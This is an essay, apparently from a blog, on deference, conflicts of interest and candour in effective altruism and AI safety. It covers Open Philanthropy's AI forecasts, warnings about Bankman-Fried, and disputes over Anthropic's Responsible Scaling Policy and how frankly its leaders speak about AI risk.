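In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) charged that Open Philanthropy and EA more generally, especially in Oxford, had held badly mistaken beliefs about AI and promoted them at the expense of saner ones, and that the mistaken beliefs controlled funding. He summarised them as a median AI timeline of 30 years or more and a chance of ruin of 10% or less. He said Open Philanthropy staff had told him that whether MIRI got money would depend on the outlook represented by Cotra's report and one by Carlsmith, which put the risk at about 5%.

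Yudkowsky also accused Carlsmith of committing a fallacy by splitting a catastrophe into many stages and multiplying their probabilities. Six stages at 80% each multiply to 26%, while six at 95% each multiply to 74%, so slightly underestimating every stage makes the final estimate much too low.

Yudkowsky asked for corrections because he had been making the charge in private and felt guilty that nobody had had a chance to refute it. He wanted evidence that, before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people with shorter timelines or greater fears had controlled substantial funding, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. He wrote that Open Philanthropy's tolerance of internal dissent would not change his mind, because organisations often let dissenters talk and then ignore them.

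In the replies to *Contradict my take*, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had once worked at a Berkeley centre funded by Open Philanthropy, agreed with the first part of his account, that around 2020 the organisation's view was roughly a 30-year median and a 10% chance of ruin. But Shah thought these beliefs had made little difference to grants for technical research. Funders usually prefer to plan for the case in which AI comes soon and is dangerous, because their money can make the most difference then.

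Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research went further, believing that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had been aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than the beliefs Yudkowsky described. He pointed to a 2016 essay in which Karnofsky wrote that a more than 10% chance of such AI before 2036 was important to his plan to prioritize AI risk so highly. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%.

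Another reply concerned a report by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy that pointed to shorter timelines. The report came out two months after ChatGPT, which might suggest that Open Philanthropy had held it back until shorter timelines became a respectable idea. Someone who had worked on the model said its basic argument was in place by December 2021 and that Davidson spent the following year on feedback and checks.

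The charge against the Oxford branch held up worst. Toby Ord reported on the EA Forum copy of *Contradict my take* that he had asked eight people at the Future of Humanity Institute in 2017 for their timelines, without showing them each other's answers. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, which gives a group median of 2034, 17 years away rather than 30.

Karnofsky admitted that his own forecasts might count as bad. In 2021 he gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060, and he now gives more than 50% by about 2031. He objected to judging decisions by forecasts, and said that between 2016 and 2022 he had spent a lot of time asking what his team should do if AI were only ten, five or three years away. He thought following the people with the shortest timelines would often have made things worse, because many of them wanted less policy work and looser grantmaking.

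Yudkowsky was not persuaded by much of this. He thought that researchers who took money from cautious funders would know what those funders wanted to hear. He cited a project that Open Philanthropy funded, in which expert forecasters ("superforecasters") gave low odds of fast progress. A commenter pointed out that these forecasters were far more sceptical of fast progress than their funder. In 2022 they expected the largest training run to cost $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030, while Cotra had predicted $1 billion for 2025. OpenAI's chief executive later said that GPT-4, released in 2023, had cost more than $100 million. Forecasters who wanted to please Open Philanthropy would have raised their numbers. Yudkowsky conceded that he should give more weight to the possibility that their mistakes were honest.

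The replies weaken his claim about funding as it applies to technical research, though most came from people who had worked with Open Philanthropy or taken its money. They do not settle what Open Philanthropy did about advocacy and publicity, which Shah said he knew nothing about. Another commenter recalled that Open Philanthropy had once considered giving MIRI between $500,000 and $1.5 million and chose the lowest amount because of the signal it would send. A funder worried about its reputation would make the same choice whatever it believed about timelines.

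Open Philanthropy's view had narrow origins. In his 2016 essay, quoted in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Contradict my take*, Karnofsky wrote that the technical advisers he had consulted most were close friends he had met through GiveWell and EA: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He warned that they were not a representative sample and that relying on them too heavily was risky. Amodei and Olah later co-founded Anthropic, whose employees have further reasons to adopt their leaders' views.

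### How the forecast has fared

Nobody can declare the forecast wrong yet, because 2050 is a long way off and no AI has sped up the world economy tenfold. Most of the people who made or relied on it have moved to earlier dates. Cotra has written that her timelines are now substantially shorter and that she defers a lot to engineers at Redwood and METR. Anyone who splits their trust between Cotra and those engineers is therefore counting some of the same opinions twice.

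Shah thinks Cotra's original dates were too late mainly because she left out how AI would speed up AI research before it became transformative, which Davidson's report added. The blogger Scott Alexander, whose essay is the subject of Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), calls Cotra's report incredibly prescient in many ways because it predicted the AI boom and the importance of scale. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes his assessment. Another reader still thinks a median of about 2050 is reasonable under Cotra's demanding definition of transformative AI, and puts his own median at 2045.

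Yudkowsky's record on the same question is hard to score because he seldom gave dates. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030, though he called it not very serious. Just after ChatGPT appeared, he wrote that parents conceiving then "may have a fair chance of their child living to see kindergarten". One commenter read these remarks as a median forecast of 2028 to 2030 and calculated that Yudkowsky would score better than Cotra if AI able to replace humanity arrived before 2037, and worse if it arrived later. The commenter put the chance of it arriving before 2037 at 55%. Yudkowsky replied that "I don't know" would have been a better answer than Cotra's.

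Medians can exaggerate the gap between two forecasters. Cotra's forecast implied about a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040, while some readers took Yudkowsky's 2021 critique to imply at least 50%. If transformative AI arrives by 2040, a forecast of 50% deserves twice as much credit as one of 25%. If it doesn't, the 25% forecast deserves one and a half times as much. Neither result would justify deferring to one forecaster and dismissing the other.

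### Deference to Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky's critics also complain that his followers defer to him too much. In April 2022 he published "Death with Dignity", a post that treated humanity's extinction by AI as almost certain. It shook many readers although it contained little new argument, and its critics took this as a sign that those readers were deferring to him. In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, responded that people should be wary of deferring too much to Yudkowsky's estimates. He described Yudkowsky's record as fairly mixed at best and criticized his tendency to hold dramatic views with too much confidence.

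Garfinkel's examples included Yudkowsky's 1999 prediction that nanotechnology would probably soon wipe out humanity, and his later expectation that his own team could build AGI before 2010. A defender replied that Yudkowsky was barely 20 in 1999 and had since disowned those opinions, so quoting them was like digging up an old school essay. Garfinkel rejected the comparison because few students found an organisation and spend years trying to prevent a catastrophe they expect within about a decade. He added that the early prediction closely resembled the one Yudkowsky was making in 2022.

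Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked from the start, and he later admitted that he had not done enough to justify his conclusion. He had asserted that Yudkowsky's early insight and early mistakes at least cancelled out, without really weighing them. He also wished he had explained how he chose the examples. But he stood by the principle that people deciding how far to trust a thinker, including newcomers who hear only about the successes, need to know the thinker's record.

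Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied that people who never make bold claims have no embarrassing record to find, so a search for past mistakes favours cautious people over those who think of new ideas first. He agreed that too many people deferred too much to Yudkowsky and that Yudkowsky was probably overconfident, but thought deference was mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously. Garfinkel answered that being original and giving reliable probabilities are separate skills. He thought most people in the movement already took AI risk seriously by 2022 and needed to know whether the chance of death was 5% or 99%. Garfinkel's argument is stronger for estimating that chance.

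No good measurement compares how much rationalists defer to Yudkowsky with how much people in EA defer to Open Philanthropy. In the 2022 survey, fewer people named Yudkowsky than Cotra, but the survey covered both groups together. Shah saw "a ton of deference" to Yudkowsky among rationalists and a lot of deference to Open Philanthropy elsewhere, and guessed that both came more from a reputation for good thinking than from control over money. He thought both groups underestimated how much they deferred.

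Leaders can also underestimate how much others defer to them. Yudkowsky disliked the title of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress that Kokotajlo helped to write, because he expected its authors to lose credibility when 2027 came. He said nothing because he did not expect anyone to listen. Kokotajlo told him that the team had interviewed him early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had objected. Yudkowsky noted his silence as a possible mistake.

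### Who had checked Bankman-Fried

The collapse of FTX in November 2022 tested deference on a subject unrelated to AI. People could have looked into Bankman-Fried's honesty at the time, unlike a forecast for 2050, which can't be checked yet.

In April 2018 a group of staff quit Alameda Research, Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm, including its co-founder Tara Mac Aulay, a former head of the Centre for Effective Altruism. She later said they had left partly because of concerns about risk management and business ethics. Time magazine reported in March 2023, from interviews with seven people, that former colleagues and others had repeatedly warned EA leaders that Bankman-Fried was dishonest and negligent. The leaders it named included William MacAskill, Holden Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, who later ran FTX's grantmaking arm, the Future Fund.

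These warnings did not concern the fraud that sent Bankman-Fried to prison, and the early employees told Time that they had not foreseen fraud on that scale. Lawyers hired by the Centre for Effective Altruism's parent charity found no evidence that anyone there had known of it. A leader who heard one side of a bitter split at a start-up might reasonably have wondered about the other.

Some leaders nevertheless vouched for Bankman-Fried. In March 2022 MacAskill suggested him to Elon Musk as a partner in buying Twitter. Musk asked by text whether MacAskill vouched for him, and MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" The messages became public that autumn in a lawsuit over the purchase.

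Ordinary members' assumptions are harder to document. After the collapse, some wrote that they had taken the leaders' closeness to Bankman-Fried as a sign that someone had vetted him. The leaders could in turn point to professional investors. Temasek, the Singaporean state investor, said it had spent about eight months examining FTX before it invested, and it lost $275 million. Sequoia Capital, a leading venture capital firm, wrote off more than $200 million. These investors had access to the company and missed the fraud, so a philosopher asking a few searching questions would probably have missed it too.

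Former Alameda staff had worked with Bankman-Fried and seen how he treated rules and colleagues. Their reports reached a few leaders but went little further, so members who relied on those leaders learned of their confidence in him but not of the reports that might have reduced it. The leaders had some excuse for not repeating the accusations, which were unproven and came from one side of a quarrel, but they could still have declined to vouch for him.

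## Anthropic's commitments and how frankly its allies speak

People in EA also vouch for Anthropic. Some have invested in it or sat on its trust, and many of the movement's safety researchers work there, so an outsider may assume that careful people have examined the company and approve of it. Nothing known about Anthropic resembles the fraud at FTX. Critics complain that the company gained a reputation for safety from promises it later dropped, and that its allies describe both the company and the dangers of AI too gently. Parts of this complaint can be checked against Anthropic's dated policies and its leaders' public remarks.

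### The case for a safety-minded company at the frontier

In March 2023 Anthropic explained why people who fear advanced AI would build it. It argued that some of the worst dangers might arise only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models, so safety researchers need models near the frontier. Anthropic accepted that building them could speed up the release of dangerous technology. It said it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, put safety research ahead of a public release, and begun to release it only once the gap between it and publicly available models had narrowed.

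Anthropic also hoped that competitors would copy its precautions, a process it calls a "race to the top". OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), according to Anthropic (2026), and California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require companies to publish such frameworks. Anthropic has an interest in promoting this account, but the order of events supports it. It is harder to tell whether the copied policies have made anyone safer.

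The rest of the case is a comparison with a world without Anthropic. Carlsmith felt worse about the industry when he pictured it without the company. He added that the comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Hiring a safety researcher who would otherwise be at OpenAI or a university is not a pure gain.

Critics put more weight on the harm, because a strong extra competitor gives the others a reason to hurry. According to the journalist Karen Hao, Dario Amodei was already the one at OpenAI who insisted on using ten thousand chips at once to train GPT-3. Suppose that Anthropic's research and example lower the chance of a catastrophe by two percentage points, and the extra competition raises it by one. Founding the company was then a good idea, but if the figures are reversed, it was a terrible one. Several critics have pointed out that Anthropic has apparently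 never published its own estimate of either figure.

### Why Carlsmith joined

On 3 November 2025 Carlsmith explained why he was leaving Open Philanthropy to help write Claude's "model spec", the document that sets out how the model should behave. He had first done a three-month trial at Anthropic. He acknowledged the standard objection that the danger comes from AIs that disobey their instructions, so better instructions will not help much. He answered that an obedient AI could also cause a catastrophe if its instructions were bad, as King Midas found when he got exactly what he asked for. He also thought the work suited him and that, after years of writing about AI companies from a distance, he would learn a lot inside one.

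Carlsmith judged Anthropic good for the world on balance, though he was less sure than he wanted to be. He did not think his decision depended on this, because he knew people doing good work at institutions he considered worse.

He put the chance that the technology would destroy humanity's future in double digits, and wrote that Anthropic had a serious chance of playing an important part in that. He thought that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive. In his view, the only good reason to try building it was that somebody else would do it anyway. He thought Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race, and wished he were more confident that it would.

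One reader replied that Carlsmith had made a complete argument against working at Anthropic and then drawn the opposite conclusion. Another thought he had weighed the objections differently. His position is at least consistent. He thinks a well-coordinated world would stop every company from building superintelligence, but that in the actual world the others would keep racing if Anthropic quit alone.

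A commenter asked why Carlsmith, who would help to judge Claude, should accept shares that might lose a fortune if he judged it unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He decided to accept the shares for the time being, partly to give money away and partly for ordinary reasons such as security and perhaps raising children, but said he would give them up if he came to think they were a mistake. An Anthropic employee wrote that they hardly thought about the value of their own shares when they argued internally for something costly. When someone pointed out that people do not notice everything that influences them, the employee agreed, but thought that colleagues, status and the pleasure of being in the know were much stronger influences than the shares.

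Carlsmith's post is evidence against the idea that Anthropic forbids its staff to talk about extinction. He showed it to the company's communications team before he published it, and he agreed with Anthropic that he would need approval only for writing about his own work there. But he was a well-known recruit who negotiated his terms in advance, and a junior engineer may feel less free to speak. Another commenter noticed that many Anthropic employees seem to share Carlsmith's views, while the company's lobbyists do not promote them to politicians.

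### Samin's case against trusting Anthropic

In late 2025 the AI safety campaigner Mikhail Samin published a long critique arguing that Anthropic had become an ordinary frontier company trying to win the AI race, and that its staff should not trust its leaders unless the company changed its governance. He admitted that other frontier companies were even worse.

His evidence varies widely in quality. Anyone can check some of his claims against public documents, but others depend on sources he could not name.

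| Samin's claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Anthropic removed promises from its RSP without announcing it | Dated versions of the policy |
| Anthropic made departing staff sign secret agreements not to criticise it | Public statements by people who saw or signed them, and Anthropic's admission |
| Co-founder Jack Clark misdescribed a New York AI bill | Clark's post and the bill |
| Amodei told investors that Anthropic would not push the frontier | The memories of people who talked to him |
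| Anthropic tried to kill a California AI bill | Public letters for the changes it wanted, unnamed sources for the motive |
| Clark pressed a congressman in December 2024 to override state AI laws | Unnamed sources |
| Anthropic's representatives privately opposed compulsory safety policies in Europe | Unnamed sources |

The clearest case is Anthropic's secret agreements, which barred departing employees who signed them from criticising the company or revealing that they had promised not to. OpenAI had dropped similar agreements after an outcry in May 2024, but Anthropic did not publicly address its own until Habryka exposed them that July. Co-founder Sam McCandlish then wrote that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and regretted that some of the agreements had been "unclear on this point". Neel Nanda, who had signed one, said that his explicitly forbade him to mention it. Anthropic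 has since released people from the agreements, and Carlsmith says that McCandlish has clarified his remark. McCandlish's first account was still misleading, because Nanda's agreement was clear.

The RAISE Act, a New York bill, applies only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. Clark warned that its fines were a risk to "smaller companies". That phrase could be accurate, since a start-up with fifty employees and rich investors could spend that much, but most readers would have pictured companies with far less money.

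The most important claim, and one of the hardest to settle, is that Anthropic promised to hold back from releasing frontier models. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, recalled that a talk with Amodei in October 2022 left him thinking Anthropic would build the strongest models for research but release only the second-best. Moskovitz had much the same understanding and took it as a commitment. According to Samin, so did Nishad Singh, a former FTX executive. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and announced that it led the frontier. Some employees later said that holding back had been a priority for a while but never a policy. Since three people with no obvious reason to coordinate remember the same thing, Amodei probably did give that impression, but their memories cannot show whether he promised anything. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic was sincerely reluctant, because it took costly steps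 to hold back, and that benefiting from that reluctance and later abandoning it is different from breaking a promise. He adds that a broken promise would make the company's other commitments less credible.

The California bill, SB 1047, would have made the largest developers write safety plans and follow them. Anthropic asked for changes, including one that would let the state sue only if a catastrophe had happened or was imminent. By Samin's count, legislators met five of its nine requests in full and three in part. Anthropic then wrote a fairly favourable letter but never formally supported the bill. Samin thinks this let it tell its staff that it had backed the bill and tell Amazon, a major investor, that it had not. On the public evidence, Anthropic weakened the bill and then helped it a little. Samin concedes that the letter also undercut the opponents' most alarming claims, and xAI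 was the only other frontier company to help in this way.

Amodei's position has shifted too. In July 2023 he told the Senate that the law should require tests and audits while a model is in training. Two years later he wrote in a newspaper that state laws, like federal ones, should focus narrowly on transparency.

Samin argues that honest learning would push a company's views in various directions, whereas Anthropic's have kept moving towards what suits its business. If each change of mind were a coin toss, all ten out of ten would favour the company only about once in a thousand times. But Samin chose his examples because they looked bad, and a person who picks out only the heads from twenty tosses can easily show ten of them. The comparison also assumes a neutral starting point. A company that writes an ambitious policy before it knows what the safeguards cost will mostly weaken it later,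 even if everyone there is honest. A better test would list every change since 2021, including the ones that cost Anthropic money, and have someone other than Samin or Anthropic classify them.

The best reply in the comments accepted much of Samin's evidence but called a coordinated plot to deceive the staff extremely implausible, partly because Anthropic employs many people of the sort who left OpenAI in protest. The commenter thought the more likely causes were leaders' biased beliefs, flattering accounts of events that did not feel like deception to the people giving them, careless decisions, and unfinished tasks. Samin answered that this was close to his own view. The two could therefore accept the same facts and still disagree about how much harm such failures do, which depends heavily on how dangerous AI is, as Samin acknowledges. Someone who thinks extinction unlikely can read his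 whole list and still conclude that Anthropic is a flawed company with better safety work than its rivals.

### What the old scaling policy promised

Anthropic published the first RSP in September 2023. Under its if-then commitments, if a model reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards and stop training or releasing models until they were ready. It called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels. ASL-2 applied to the models of the time and ASL-3 to more dangerous ones, and Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined. In the 2023 text it also undertook to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to define the tests for each level before it trained a model at the level below.

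The promise had exceptions. The 2023 policy allowed for looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened disaster. In October 2024 Anthropic added a footnote saying it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections.

Samin compared the versions and found that by October 2024 Anthropic had removed its promises to plan for a pause and to define tests in advance. Anthropic announced neither change at the time. It mentioned the change about tests in a change log the following spring, but gave the wrong version number. In May 2025, a week before Claude Opus 4 became the first model to need ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed that level's protection against theft by its own employees. It did put the rest of ASL-3 into effect, including filters that block dangerous requests about biology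 and chemistry.

### The February 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared". Every three to six months it also publishes a report on the risks of its models, which outside experts must review in some circumstances. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commitments that were dropped included one not to move ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Whether Anthropic would slow down now depends on its rivals, and an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers "Commitments Related to Competitors". By July Anthropic had revised the new policy four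 more times.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite.

- **Unclear thresholds:** Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. A longer laboratory study had ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, stronger models are available.
- **Politics:** Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and cared more about competitiveness.
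- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach:** The think tank RAND has judged that nobody can yet protect a model from the most capable state hackers, and that doing so will probably take help from the national security agencies.

The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic's old policy gave it an incentive to delay declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, since it would then have to adopt costly safeguards or even pause. If tests leave an even chance that a model has crossed the threshold, a company that would lose months by declaring it, and nothing by waiting, will be tempted to run more tests. Anthropic says it applied the safeguards anyway in doubtful cases.

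Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in the comments on his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He said he had always expected such policies to work by building a consensus that led to regulation, not by one company stopping alone, and that he had written about escape clauses before he joined Anthropic. He added that completely new projects usually change beyond recognition, and that he would never have agreed that only the details of this one would change. He accepted that there was probably some truth in the claim that people had relied on the promise, but was surprised at how few specific examples he had seen of who promised what to whom.

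Habryka replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company, like Ulysses tied to the mast. They said this when he complained about the vaguer promise not to push the frontier, adding that the RSP was explicit and that he should hold Anthropic to it. He had no quarrel with what Karnofsky himself had said over the years. But he argued that a company hasn't made a commitment if it can change it whenever it likes, and that if the RSP had always depended on what other companies did, Anthropic should have said so plainly.

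Aysja Johnson agreed that people had expected changes, but thought they had expected adjustments to the safeguards, not the removal of the if-then structure. She said the rewrite broke a meaningful promise on which people had based their careers, and she thought the new policy was less safe. Other commenters complained that Karnofsky had given too little prominence to his remark that the world cannot leave AI safety to the companies, and that Anthropic should be saying so as loudly as it could. A defender of the policy replied that publishing risks and inviting outside reviewers is how a company acts on that belief. One reader objected that nobody was discussing the fortune Karnofsky stood to gain through his marriage to an Anthropic founder.

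Karnofsky's defence works better as an argument for changing the 2023 policy than as an account of what it meant. Mowshowitz notes that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments. Habryka's conversations are private, but they fit the public record. In March 2024 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, wrote that Anthropic would "scale and deploy only within the confines of the RSP". Karnofsky says Hubinger thinks critics misrepresent this remark. The 2023 policy's exceptions were much narrower than the new rule, so outsiders who took the policy as a promise to stop had good reason to.

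The timing also weakens Anthropic's argument from competition. Its competitors were already racing in 2023, when some critics predicted that the promise would not last. By October 2024, before Donald Trump's election changed the mood in Washington, Anthropic had dropped its commitment to plan for a pause.

On the other hand, Anthropic did more than a purely decorative policy would have required. It built the ASL-3 filters, applied them when it was not certain that it had to, and openly announced the end of the pause commitment in February 2026. On this evidence, the RSP as a whole was not safetywashing, even in the wide sense, because it led to real safeguards. The promise to pause, however, comes close to safetywashing in the wide sense, because employees used it to reassure critics, and presumably recruits, and it gave them much less assurance than they were told. Proving safetywashing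 in the narrow sense would take a memo or a witness showing that Anthropic's leaders expected in 2023 to abandon the promise when it became burdensome, and nobody has produced one. Most likely, the leaders meant the promise and their staff oversold it.

Habryka estimated that about 60% of the AI safety community's talent and money had gone into plans that combined tests with conditional commitments. He thought the community should instead have told politicians early that progress was too fast. Others thought his estimate was too high. Karnofsky argued that if politicians would not support even conditional limits, campaigns for an immediate pause seemed to have had even less chance of success. One reader who had once disagreed with Habryka wrote that his view of RSPs had held up better than their own.

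### Playing down the link with EA

In March 2025 a writer on the EA Forum complained that Anthropic's leaders were being evasive about their connection to effective altruism. When Wired asked Daniela Amodei, the company's president, about the movement, she said she was "not the expert" on it, did not identify with the terminology, and had the impression that it was "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell said she had met effective altruists at the company but that "it's not a theme of the organization or anything".

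The forum writer compared these remarks with the company's ties to EA through investors, trustees, pledges and marriages. Others added that Amodei and Karnofsky's wedding page in 2017 said they were both excited about effective altruism. The writer thought Anthropic's leaders could have said that many people there were motivated by EA principles without having to call themselves EAs. Because the links were so easy to verify, the evasion made the writer doubt that the company would be honest when more was at stake.

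An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist accepted part of this. They said EA had influenced the company far more than almost any other large company, though much less than an actual EA organisation, and that the quotations alone were misleading. They added that it is hard to look good when a journalist searches years of remarks for the most hypocritical ones. Some commenters thought it unfair to use a wedding page against anyone, while others said that people building a technology that may reshape the world have to expect it. Several attributed the distancing from EA to the damage FTX had done to its name, but one argued that disowning the movement made the damage worse, because every respectable person who stopped representing it publicly weakened it further.

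Nobody can refute Amodei's remark that she does not identify with the term. Her statement that she was "not the expert" is true if the experts are people like her husband, but it would have led a Wired reader to believe, falsely, that she knew little about the subject. Askell's claim about the company is more defensible than it looks, because the thirty or so employees who registered for an EA conference in early 2026 were a small part of the staff. But in the spring of 2025 every member of the trust meant to watch over Anthropic had strong links to EA, and an answer that left this out told the public less than it needed to know about who was in charge.

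### Bensinger's charge and the replies

In spring 2026 the argument about candour widened to include Anthropic's allies. When asked on X what EA had done wrong about AI, Rob Bensinger, who had worked at MIRI for 13 years, said that people in EA tended to manage impressions instead of plainly saying what they thought. He also accused them of "modest epistemology", distrusting one's own reasoning when it departs from respectable opinion, and of using it selectively to dismiss views they disliked.

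Bensinger attributed three views to Dario Amodei and "a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people":

- AI will soon be vastly superhuman, but a good scientist does not speculate about dangers that nobody can observe yet.
- People who doubt that researchers can control AI must prove it, but so must people who believe that governments can cooperate to stop it.
- Those who are worried should play down their fears so that they keep their influence for later.

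He objected to the second view in particular, because in other kinds of engineering the builder has to show that a structure is safe.

Scott Alexander replied that this was untrue. Karnofsky had publicly given even odds of doom and called the situation terrifying. Amodei had said there was a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", and that he wished the world had five or ten more years before AGI. Alexander thought they sounded different from MIRI because they held different beliefs. He accused MIRI and some pause campaigners of undermining everyone else's strategy, and said that MIRI's early enthusiasm for superintelligence had helped start the race.

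Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research thought both men were confused. He knew the people who had worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy and said Bensinger's description did not fit them at all, because they had worried about superintelligence for years and had never pressed him to play down his fears. He thought Bensinger's first two points described Anthropic's leaders reasonably well, though he did not think they saw themselves as coordinating with safety advocates. He believed Amodei sincerely put the chance of an AI takeover below 5%, which Shlegeris considered indefensible. He also said some people in EA did equivocate about their beliefs, though Open Philanthropy's AI staff did so less than many.

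Alexander accepted most of these criticisms and withdrew the claim that MIRI had a strategy of undermining others. Bensinger apologised and called his wording needlessly confusing and sloppy. He said he had put his own criticisms into his summary of other people's views, and agreed that many past and present Open Philanthropy staff were reasonable.

He then restated the charge against Anthropic in a testable form. He argued that because critics could always find a few frightening quotations, the fair measure was the average message, weighted by how prominently the company displayed it. By that measure, Anthropic sounded like an ordinary business that took its responsibilities seriously. Its home page carried no warning that its product might kill everyone, and Amodei had given his 25% figure only when an interviewer asked for it. If 50,000 people hear the interview and ten million read only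 a cheerful product announcement, fewer than one in two hundred have heard the warning.

Nobody has measured this, but it would not be difficult. A researcher could collect everything that Anthropic and Amodei published in a year, have readers rate how alarming each item was without knowing its author, and weight the ratings by audience. The result would depend on the year. Bensinger quoted Amodei's Senate testimony of July 2023, in which he called long-term risks "abstract and distant". By September 2026 Amodei was warning about AI at the United Nations.

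The 25% figure also shows why quotations alone cannot settle the dispute. Alexander believes Amodei gives a high probability to a permanent dictatorship, which would let him put the chance of some kind of disaster at 25% and the chance of an AI takeover below 5%. But, as Bensinger complained, a listener cannot tell from "really, really badly" which disaster Amodei has in mind, and the 5% comes from Shlegeris's report of Amodei's views, not from a published statement.

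Other parts of the argument rest entirely on memory. Habryka thought Bensinger had described Anthropic's leaders fairly well, and also, by his best guess, the heads of Coefficient Giving and the Centre for Effective Altruism. He recalled Ajeya Cotra saying similar things some years earlier about refusing to speculate and playing down fears. When someone doubted this, both sides asked ChatGPT to search her writings, and it found no clear example. The nearest match was her request that readers not pass on her draft forecast in simplified form. Habryka said he was about 75% confident that the remarks were in writing, rather than in conversations or private documents that he could not easily find. Without a source, Cotra cannot answer the charge and nobody else can assess it.

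Luke Muehlhauser had already given the best explanation of how two honest people can sound so different. In a post on the EA Forum, he wrote that his inside view since 2010 had been that if anyone built superintelligence under anything close to current conditions, "probably everyone dies (or is severely disempowered)". Only his word supports the date, but it is easy to believe because he ran MIRI from 2011 to 2015. He held this view while he sat on Anthropic's board and recommended grants for Open Philanthropy. His overall view, which gave some weight to people who disagreed with him, was more agnostic. He thought he and Yudkowsky differed less in what they felt able to say in company than in how confident they thought anyone could be about a technology that does not exist yet.

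On this account, someone who says the outcome is hard to predict may be hiding a stark private opinion or honestly reporting one adjusted for other people's views. If a grantmaker's own reasoning gives an 80% chance of catastrophe and colleagues' estimates average 10%, giving the two figures equal weight yields 45%. The grantmaker can truthfully say 80% or 45%, though Bensinger would hear 45% as spin, and could give both figures by adding one sentence.

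## Practices that critics and defenders propose

One of the simplest remedies for distorted judgment in AI safety is to mention that a speaker has a conflict of interest. This takes only an extra sentence, less than most remedies require, but people in EA still disagree about it.

### "Just argue the object point"

In May 2026 Nick Laing, who works in global health in Uganda, complained in the replies to Abraham Rowe's essay that people on the EA Forum don't like giving any weight to conflicts of interest, even when the person arguing has a huge amount to gain. He summed up their attitude as "Just argue the object point", meaning that people should discuss the claim, not the speaker. A commenter asked for an example of someone telling him this, and he did not give one. But another commenter wrote that it is better to debate the merits of specific projects than "general vibes".

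Laing also thought that people were too quick to trust that money and power from AI companies would not change those who gained them. Ben West disputed the usual examples of this. He thought Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had wanted to make a profit from the start, and that the founders of Mechanize, a start-up whose work many in EA consider harmful, simply held unusual moral and empirical views.

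Laing's best example was Karnofsky's defence of the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which he found less convincing than Karnofsky's usual arguments. He said that Karnofsky's wife owns the company, an exaggeration, since she owns close to 1.8% of it. He wanted people to keep discussing the arguments but give somewhat less weight to the opinions of people with money or power at stake. West did not deny that convenience can affect judgment. He said that he would find it very easy to ignore the possibility that nematodes are conscious, and that this made it harder to think clearly about animals.

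There are good reasons to leave people's interests out of a debate about their arguments. A shareholder's statement can still be true, and nearly everyone in this debate has some interest, so opponents could trade accusations for years without learning whether a policy works. One commenter thought the habit of leaving interests out was a reaction to people on the political left who refuse to listen to anyone with the wrong associations. But listeners often have to take part of an argument on trust, as the Institute of Medicine committee replied when doctors also asked for interests to be left out.

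### How much to discount

Suppose a listener thinks a safety policy has a 50% chance of being sound. A well-informed speaker with nothing at stake endorses 90% of sound policies and 30% of unsound ones. Out of 200 policies, half of them sound, this speaker endorses 90 sound ones and 30 unsound ones. An endorsement therefore raises the listener's estimate to 90/120, or 75%.

Another speaker works for the company that wrote the policy, and endorses 95% of sound policies and 80% of unsound ones. That makes 95 sound and 80 unsound, so this speaker's endorsement raises the chance only to 95/175, or about 54%. In general, if *p* is the listener's starting probability, and the speaker endorses a share *a* of sound policies and *b* of unsound ones, the new probability is

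*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Suppose the listener can also check the argument with a test that 90% of sound policies pass but only 10% of unsound ones do, regardless of who is speaking.

| What the listener learns | Speaker with no stake | Speaker with a stake |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker endorses the policy | 75% | 54% |
| The speaker endorses it and it passes the check | 96% | 91% |
| The speaker rejects it | 13% | 20% |

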